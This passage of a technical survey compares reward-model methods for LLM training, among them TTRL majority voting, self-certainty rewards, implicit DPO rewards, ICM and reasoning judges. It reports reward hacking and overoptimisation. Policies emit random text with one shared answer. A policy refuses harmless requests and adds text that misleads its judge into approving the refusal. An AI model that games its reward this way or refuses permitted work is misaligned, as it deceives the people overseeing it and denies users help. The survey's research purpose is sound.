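Unlike WorldPM, Skywork-Reward-V2 and POLAR, GRAM tracked quality during optimisation. Its gold reward model was trained on preferences from AlpacaFarm, a dataset closely matched to the test prompts.

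With best-of-N selection, the answers that the baseline reward models chose began to get worse at about 54 samples per prompt (a KL divergence of about 3 nats). GRAM largely avoided this decline up to 244 samples. The difference was greater in reinforcement learning with PPO. With the baselines, answer quality began to fall early even as the reward scores rose, whereas with GRAM, and later GRAM-R², both kept rising. However, the gold model used to measure quality was also Llama-based and may share some of the reward models' biases.

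Both projects began from the same fine-tuned Llama policy, so their final results are roughly comparable. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a baseline system's, before and after adjusting for length.

| Reward model, 8B | Labelled pairs | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| Generative | 400,000 | 6.75 | 5.80 |
| GRAM | 400,000 | 12.63 | 11.12 |
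| Generative | 1 million | 11.62 | 10.24 |
| GRAM-R² | 1 million, plus 40,500 with reasons | 15.62 | 13.80 |

With 400,000 labelled pairs, the unlabelled stage and smoothing almost doubled the win rate. But a plain generative model trained on a million labelled pairs from more varied sources did nearly as well as GRAM. Collecting more labels is therefore a serious alternative to an unlabelled stage where public labels are plentiful.

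The way the team chose the final policies may have exaggerated the differences. They saved each policy every 200 steps and kept the version with the highest reward score on validation prompts. If that score came from the reward model used in training, they would have tended to pick overoptimised policies for the weaker reward models.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that a generative reward model's advantage in comparing answers doesn't necessarily help a policy. They trained generative and discriminative reward models on HelpSteer3, and the generative one was clearly better at ranking pairs. When they used its probability for the preferred letter as the reward, as GRAM does, the policy scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval, against 30.5% with the discriminative model. This probability partly reflects how sure the model is, and after written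 reasoning it often collapses towards 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how much better one answer is. This also casts some doubt on the confidence filter in GRAM-R², which relies on probabilities produced after reasoning.

They instead have the reward model compare each response with several fixed "anchor" responses from a reference policy, and use the number of anchors the response beats as the reward, ignoring the probabilities. This raised the AlpacaEval score to 35.8%, and to 37.5% when a majority of eight judgements decided each comparison. The anchors need no labels, but the method takes a lot of compute. With eight anchors and eight votes, scoring a single response takes 64 written judgements, whereas a discriminative model makes one pass.

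## Rewards read out of the model itself

GRAM-R² first learned from a million labelled pairs, then trained on its own judgements. Other researchers have tried to do without the labels, and often without a separate reward model, by computing rewards from the policy's own answers or probabilities. This adds little computation to reinforcement learning, which already samples many responses to each prompt. However, every update to the policy also changes the source of the reward.

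### Agreement with the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained language models on test problems without using the answers. For each problem, the model writes many responses, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label:

reward = 1 if a response's answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

The researchers sampled 64 responses per problem for the vote and used 32 of them to train the model with GRPO. They ran this separately on each benchmark. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training.

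| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

The gains are large in mathematics and small on GPQA's science questions, where one model got slightly worse. On MATH-500, training on the voted answers worked almost as well as training on the correct answers to the same problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. But voting only works if a program can check whether two answers are the same, which rules out most open-ended writing.

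### Six votes for a wrong answer

Suppose the answer to a problem is 12, and a model samples ten responses. Six give 15, three give 12 and one gives 20. The pseudo-label is the majority answer, 15, so the six responses that gave 15 each get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.6, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.49. Each response that gave 15 gets a weight of +0.82, and each of the others gets −1.22. The update therefore makes 15 more likely and penalises the three correct responses as much as the one that gave 20.

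He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy for a fixed label gives that answer a probability of

p′ = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the probability of answering 15 rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If each round of training reached this optimum and the next started from there, the probability would then rise to 0.92 and 0.97, while that of the correct answer would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, 0.06 and 0.02. A real update moves only part of the way towards the optimum. A penalty tied to the original policy would stop the rise at 0.80, but researchers use much smaller values of β, such as 0.005, which raise this limit so close to 1 that it has no practical effect.

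*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong from those where it is right but loses the vote by chance. More samples reduce only the second kind of error. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer wins an outright majority in 26% of votes with ten samples and about 18% with 64. When the most probable answer is wrong, more samples make it more likely to win the vote.

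Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains on hard problems to what they call a "lucky hit", where a wrong label still produces correct rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and of ten responses, two give 15, one gives 12, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The label, 15, is wrong, but those seven responses correctly get no reward, so seven of the ten rewards are right. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were right, compared with 92% of the rewards.

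The 92% overstates how good the signal is. In the example, the only responses that earn a reward are wrong, and GRPO gives each of them a weight of +2.0, more than twice what each had when six agreed. Whenever the label is wrong, training favours a wrong answer, no matter how many of the zero rewards are correct, so the useful signal about which answers to give must come from the problems where the vote is right.

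Several 2026 papers try to limit the damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the winning answer's share of the vote on each problem and how often the winner changes, to judge when to intervene. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against the vote itself, because reducing dozens of responses to one winner discards all the other information in them.

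### Confidence as a reward

A reward based on confidence doesn't need answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. At each position i in a response, the model has a probability distribution pᵢ over the next token. Self-certainty is the average distance of these distributions from a uniform one, U:

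self-certainty = average over i of KL(U ‖ pᵢ), where KL(U ‖ pᵢ) = −(1/V) Σⱼ log(V·pᵢ(j))

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the sum runs over all of them. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The score measures how firmly the model rules out alternatives as it writes, but doesn't check whether the final answer is correct.

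Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with this reward and compared it with majority voting and with training on the true answers. LiveCodeBench tests writing code, and CRUXEval tests predicting what code will output. Entries are percentages.

| Test | Before training | True answers | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
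| MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 3.7 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Self-certainty did slightly worse than the other two rewards in mathematics but much better on code, which was not in the training data. The advantage in writing code appeared with KL penalties of 0.005 and 0.01, but with a penalty of 0.0001 or none, the LiveCodeBench score fell below its starting point. The advantage also disappeared in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with true answers, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached 30.0% and 29.6% respectively. On CRUXEval and AlpacaEval, the larger models still did better with self-certainty.

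Other measures of confidence failed quickly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token) ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. Rewarding total log-probability made responses very short, because every extra token lowers the total. Dividing the total by length made them too long. Even with self-certainty as the reward, the larger models collapsed at the start of training under the original settings, and Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses.

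### Early gains and later collapse

A more general problem is that accuracy can collapse with longer training. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on separate competition problems. With two of their three training sets, the model's best accuracy matched that of training on true answers. With the third, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

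The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the policy had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This maximises the voting reward, since identical answers make every vote unanimous and earn every response full reward. The result resembles overoptimisation against a fixed reward model, except that here the policy can also change the labels.

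He et al. found the same rise and fall with all five rewards they tested on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses, but nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset. The decline was slowest with voting and self-certainty, while rewarding probability led to very short answers and rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

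Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, report no sign of reward hacking with self-certainty, as long as they compute it with the current policy. But their runs were probably too short to show the decline that He and colleagues observed, since one pass through the 7,500 problems takes only about 59 updates at their usual batch size.

The two projects with the closest experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether to freeze the source of the reward. When Zhao and colleagues calculated self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model, the policy learned within about 100 steps to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to each answer, and its accuracy collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority votes as fixed labels and found that training became more stable. The results probably differ because the two groups froze different things. With a stored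 label, the policy can earn the reward only by matching that answer, whereas a fixed confidence measure scores any text the policy writes, including text designed to exploit it.

Early stopping also prevents the collapse. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so they could choose when to stop by checking accuracy on 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with true answers. This method needs a few outside labels. Training only on the third of problems with the clearest majorities needs no outside labels, and it avoided collapse for three passes through the data.

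Small training sets are safer too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. Once all the responses to a problem agree, they earn the same reward and GRPO has no differences to learn from. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's responses still differ, and the model can raise its reward on all of them by learning to give one standard answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to updates on one problem affecting the others through shared parameters. The method is therefore safest for adapting a model to a few specific problems, a much narrower use than replacing labels throughout training.

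### Sharpening or learning

Researchers disagree about whether these rewards teach a model anything new or only sharpen it, making it more likely to give the answers it already favours. He et al. argue that the rewards sharpen the model. Their theory predicts that voting will concentrate the policy on the initial majority answer if that answer keeps winning throughout training, and they extend the argument to the confidence rewards.

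To test this on individual problems, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems, with low entropy as the reward. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even before training, so by that measure the model already favoured the right answer.

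The evidence for learning comes from Zuo and colleagues. If training only made the model always give the answer that won each problem's initial vote, its average accuracy could not exceed the accuracy of that vote. A 1.5-billion-parameter model finished more than 20 points above this limit on AMC, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded it on every benchmark they tested. The votes also became more accurate during training.

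Another experiment by He and colleagues helps to reconcile these findings. They trained on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Two unseen problems nevertheless changed from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly. Sharpening can therefore spread between problems, and a model can beat its initial vote by becoming more consistent in methods it already knows. (Zuo and several of the same colleagues worked on both papers, so the second partly revises the optimism of the first.)

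Some of the gain also has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so something other than the mathematics must have lowered its score on the easiest. Its responses to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. The model had probably learned, in large part, to stop and give an answer that the program could read. This would also help it beat the initial vote, since responses without a readable answer can't count towards that vote.

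Most of the evidence therefore favours sharpening that carries over to new problems. The gains are still useful, because a user usually wants one reliable answer and can't inspect 64. But sharpening also means that the model's starting knowledge limits what such a reward can achieve. The same may be true of training with verified answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a pretrained model, given enough attempts, can solve as many problems as a version trained that way.

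### The reward inside a preference-trained policy

Mathematics has final answers to vote on, but the usual purpose of a reward model is to judge general preferences. One existing source of such judgements is a policy trained directly on preference pairs. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the formula behind POLAR, without its constant, to define a reward from the policy itself:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

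Here π is the policy after training and π₀ the policy before it. If training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another, their rewards differ by β log 4, or about 1.39β. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss. It still needs preference labels from outside the model, but it doesn't need a separately trained reward model.

This implicit reward model generalises differently from an ordinary one, which Razin, Lin and colleagues call explicit in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). Both can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. The explicit model calculates its score from its internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit one adds up log-probabilities token by token.

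Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step changes the score of a new response. To simplify, they assumed that the internal representations stay fixed. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

where each h is a representation, written as a list of numbers, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The score rises if the new response is represented more like the preferred one than the rejected one. Since these representations capture meaning, a paraphrase of a good response gains too.

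For an implicit reward model, how training changes a response's score also depends on the response's exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely at one position leaves less probability for alternatives such as "Certainly". Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one but uses different words.

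A small experiment shows how strong the effect can be. Prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement, and both kinds of reward model learned to prefer four responses expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

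Larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Entries are average accuracies in per cent.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
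| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit models fall furthest behind explicit ones when the wording changes, but they do not fall behind when the subject changes. After training on chat, they were about 10 points better than explicit models at judging mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The last row is uninformative because both kinds of model were close to chance.

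The experiments are also evidence against the common explanation that an implicit model must learn to produce good answers before it can recognise them. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model reached 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit one's 98.0%, but could not generate a single correct route. To rank answers correctly, it only has to raise a correct answer's probability relative to its starting value, and that probability can remain tiny.

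A policy's phrasing keeps changing during training, so sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness in a reward. Razin and colleagues measured accuracy but did not train policies on the scores. They did find that explicit models separated responses by wider margins, which earlier work had linked to faster reinforcement learning.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, take the view that a pretrained model already understands ideas such as helpfulness and truth, so developers only need to draw them out. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a whole dataset at once. It searches for the labels that maximise

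α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part measures mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, the model is given the other examples with their labels and estimates the probability of the label yᵢ. The total is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept the model has learned. The constant α, initially 50, sets the weight of this part. The second part counts contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and B better than A.

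The claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty" contradict each other, so exactly one of them is true in any consistent labelling. The same applies to "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests" and its reverse. That leaves four ways to label the four claims. The most predictable is to call the claims for honesty and correct code true, because both fit what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

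Trying every combination of labels is impossible for a large dataset, so the search starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the total and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. This lets it correct early mistakes. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

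On pairs of chatbot responses from the Alpaca dataset, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these labels reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% when trained on human labels and 65.2% when trained on labels from GPT-4o. The human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority vote of four, so the method might not beat more careful human labelling. Without the check for contradictions, the search on this dataset almost always gave every example the same label.

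Wen and colleagues also tested the method in a nearly commercial setting. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet judged which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better in chat and safety but worse in mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good.

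The gain therefore persisted through policy training, at least by this measure. However, the judge was Anthropic's own reward model for Claude 4 Opus, and an assistant could score well by sharing that model's biases. Human evaluation or checks on factual accuracy would be more convincing.

The labels' mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Labels with the same error rate but randomly placed errors worked less well, and Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the method's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, a misconception that runs through the model's knowledge could produce a coherent set of wrong labels, which the search would have no basis for correcting.

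Human judgement enters through pretraining text and the sentence that defines the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical study of this and related methods, therefore calls the search unsupervised but the full training process semi-supervised.

Wen and colleagues say that their method can elicit only concepts and skills that are already "salient" to the pretrained model. To show this, they paired poems, counted whichever one mentioned the sun as better, and asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem did not favour mentions of the sun. A developer with an unusual standard would have to supply examples or write the standard into the task description. Even then, Wen and colleagues would want people to check that the model interprets the standard as intended.

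## Reward models that reason before they judge

A generative reward model can write out its standards and reasoning before each verdict, or give several verdicts and combine them. Both methods improve accuracy by using more computation for each judgement, rather than more labels or a larger model. In reinforcement learning, this extra computation is worthwhile only if it also produces better policies.

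### Principles, critiques and votes

DeepSeek-GRM is a 27-billion-parameter reward model that researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University presented in 2025. It begins each judgement by writing principles, which are standards for judging responses to that prompt. It then critiques the responses against these principles and scores each one from 1 to 10. In the reinforcement learning stage of its training, it received a reward when it gave its highest score to the response labelled as preferred, and a penalty when it didn't. This stage used existing preference labels and didn't require people to write principles for each prompt.

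The model can use more computation by judging the same responses several times and adding up the scores. Suppose three critiques give response A scores of 7, 8 and 6, and response B scores of 7, 6 and 7. The first critique alone gives a tie, but A wins on the total by 21 to 20. A second model can also estimate how sound each critique is, so that only the best ones count. If it rejects the third critique, A wins by 15 to 13.

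The table shows average accuracy in per cent over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE.

| Critiques per judgement | All critiques counted | Best critiques only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Eight critiques give most of the benefit, and another 24 add less than a point. Filtering the critiques helps more than adding votes, since eight filtered critiques outperform 32 unfiltered ones.

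The DeepSeek team also found that, on RewardBench, 32 unfiltered critiques from the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as a single critique from a 671-billion-parameter model. The smaller model needs less memory, but generating 32 critiques with it takes roughly 23 times as much computation if the critiques are equally long, because the larger model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

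These results are all accuracies on static benchmarks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that earlier work on reasoning reward models did not systematically test them in policy training. Two studies from 2026 did, and their results at first seem contradictory.

### Accurate judges and weaker story writers

Angel Raychev, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov studied creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, released in October 2026. Their gold reward model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench, labelled by readers' votes. They used it to relabel another set of story pairs, then trained smaller reward models, or judges, on those pairs. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only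 the verdict.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. At 4 billion parameters, training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. Voting over 5 or 16 verdicts added only a little.

The team then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair before writing new ones. The gold model compared stories from different points in training, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, where a gap of D points means that the higher-rated policy should win with probability

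1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at a rating of 961, and the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803. With that 158-point gap, the first policy would win about 71% of comparisons. The policy trained by the reasoning judge then fell to 501, so its peak version would beat it about 85% of the time. As it fell, the reasoning judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, which is the usual sign of overoptimisation. The final figure of 501 is unreliable, since the policy was at 577 ten steps earlier.

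The answer-only judge gave the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. These ratings come from one pool of all the policies, so the gap for the 4-billion pair differs slightly from the one above.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only peak minus reasoning peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
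| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals for five of the seven leads exclude zero. They account only for the limited number of comparisons, not for variation between training runs.

A more accurate version of the same judge didn't always train a better policy. A reasoning judge saved after 250 training steps was 79.2% accurate, yet it trained a stronger policy than the version saved after 300 steps, which was 82.3% accurate. Making an answer-only judge larger did improve the policy, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But for a 4-billion-parameter policy, a 4-billion answer-only judge gave a slightly higher peak score than a 14-billion reasoning judge (1,488 against 1,451).

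### How far to trust the reversal

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently. Supervised fine-tuning trained the answer-only judges directly on the correct letter, while GRPO rewarded the reasoning judges for a correct verdict, whatever reasoning came before it.

The gold model is also a questionable measure of quality. It agrees with readers' votes on only 79% of held-out pairs, all written by people, and nobody tested it against human opinion of the policies' stories. It belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges and, like the ones that came out ahead, answers without reasoning, so the answer-only judges may share more of its biases. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing.

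In a follow-up, a different and larger Qwen3 model compared the best policies in two settings. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%). The split was 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges and 17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges. In the 4-billion setting, it therefore slightly favoured the reasoning judge's policy, which the gold model had rated much lower. The follow-up is inconclusive. The study is good evidence that static accuracy can mislead a developer, but much weaker evidence that answer-only judges produce better stories.

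### When the gold model reasons too

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, found the opposite ranking with a gold model that reasons. Their gold model, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on these scores, then used the judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps. Agreement with the gold model is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

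| Judge | Agreement with gold model | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer only | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, answer only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold model first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold model first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

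Static agreement again failed to predict the outcome. The last 8-billion-parameter judge and the 14-billion-parameter judge with criteria differ by less than half a point in static agreement, yet only the 8-billion judge trained policies that the gold model kept rating higher. The outcome depended on whether the judge had first learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning. This largely reconciles the two studies, because the reasoning judges in the story-writing experiment were trained by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained this way led to overoptimisation in both studies.

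The other reasoning judges produced highly rated policies, but when Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of them, they found that it consistently refused harmless requests and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. Warning against this in the gold model's instructions did not stop it. The same policy won about 90% of creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the opponent.

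A judge that reasons like the gold model can therefore train a policy to exploit the weaknesses that judge and gold model share. GRAM and several other methods rely on a rising gold score as evidence, but the score can rise without the responses improving, so someone has to read the responses.

### Reasoning trained to help a score

LatentRM combines written reasoning with the numerical score of a discriminative model (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*). It uses two networks that start from the same language model. A generator reads a prompt with all its candidate responses and writes an evaluation. A scorer then reads the prompt, the responses and the evaluation, and outputs a number for each response.

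For a prompt and responses x, a correct ranking y and a piece of reasoning z, training maximises

average over z of log P(y | x, z)

With two responses, P is the Bradley–Terry probability, and a standard extension covers longer rankings. The scorer learns to assign the correct ranking a higher probability given the reasoning. The generator's reward is the log of that probability, so it learns to write whatever reasoning most helps the scorer rank correctly. "Latent" means the training data contain no reasoning to copy.

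Suppose the generator writes two evaluations of the same pair of responses. The scorer assigns the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 with the first evaluation and 0.6 with the second. The rewards are the natural logs of these probabilities, −0.11 and −0.51. Subtracting their average gives +0.20 and −0.20, so training makes the first, more useful evaluation more likely. A reward based only on whether the verdict is correct would treat the two evaluations as equal, because both favor the right response.

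Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM and three alternatives from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 43,201 examples. One alternative, the multitask model, has a generator and a scorer like LatentRM, but its generator is rewarded for the ranking it writes itself. Rank correlation is 1 when a predicted ranking is perfect and 0 when it is unrelated to the true one. The other columns give percentage accuracy on unfamiliar data.

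| Reward model | Rank correlation, familiar data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 0.673 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Generative | 0.588 | 81.3 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 0.706 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

As in GRAM's preliminary comparison, the discriminative model did better than the generative one on familiar data and worse on RM-Bench. LatentRM beat both on all four measures. Most of its advantage comes from giving a scorer reasoning as input, which the multitask model also does. Training the reasoning to improve the scoring added 0.2 to 1.2 points of accuracy, and each result comes from a single run. The discriminative model scored each response separately, while the others received the candidates together, so part of the gain may come from direct comparison.

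Reasoning didn't help everywhere. On familiar safety data, LatentRM's rank correlation was 0.850, compared with 0.929 for the discriminative model. On PPE's instruction-following questions, LatentRM's accuracy was 55.4%, compared with the discriminative model's 64.1%.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies for 100 steps. In length-adjusted comparisons, an AI judge preferred LatentRM's policy to the discriminative model's 58.5% of the time and to the untrained policy 56.9% of the time. LatentRM's policy had win rates of 51.5% against the generative model's policy and 52.0% against the multitask model's, which could easily be chance with about 1,000 comparisons. The run was also much shorter than the 700 to 1,000 steps it took for the misleading strategy to take off in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

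### Why an accurate judge can train a policy badly

This is partly because the responses in a benchmark differ from those a policy produces. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on varying mixtures of a policy's own responses and other models' responses, with an existing reward model as the gold standard. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores.

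| Pairs from the policy in training | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on other models' responses (%) | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 76.2 | 0.314 |
| Half | 64.0 | 75.8 | 0.555 |
| All | 66.0 | 63.0 | 0.630 |
| Constructed model | 100 | 100 | 0.111 |

On a benchmark of other models' responses, the reward model in the first row would score well above the one in the third, even though it is much worse at judging responses from the policy it has to train. In these experiments, reward models with this combination of accuracies trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

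The last column matters because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one reward model gives three responses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their accuracy is identical, but the second model's differences from the mean score are 40 times smaller, so the push towards the best response is 40 times weaker. Its reward variance, the average squared difference from the mean, is 1,600 times smaller.

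Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. In their main experiment, the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised gold reward more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy still matters in longer training, where less accurate models stop helping sooner and can start to do harm.

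Low variance probably wasn't the problem in the story-writing study. Online DPO uses only which story won, so the size of a judge's scores has no effect. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which also removes much of the effect of low variance but can magnify noise when the scores are nearly equal.

A more general problem is that the effect of a judge's errors depends on which pairs it mislabels. Let Δ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the better response than that of the worse one. The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ) with a correct label and −log σ(−βΔ) with a reversed one. Reversing the label therefore changes the gradient by β times the gradient of Δ, which varies from pair to pair. Two judges that are wrong equally often can push a policy in very different directions if they mislabel different pairs.

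Training a policy also changes how often the judge makes an error. A judge might be 99% accurate on a benchmark and fail only on pairs that contain a particular kind of misleading text. If the policy occasionally writes such text and the judge rewards it, training makes the text more common, until the error affects most of the responses the judge scores.

Written reasoning does not prevent this if only the verdict earns a reward. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with those of human annotators. In one example, two advertisements had to stay within 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right advertisement, but its reasons were that the text used emoji and was labelled as having fewer than 100 characters. It matched none of the annotator's four reasons, while the larger o3 checked the length and matched three. A policy trained on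 o3-mini's verdicts could learn to add the label and ignore the limit.

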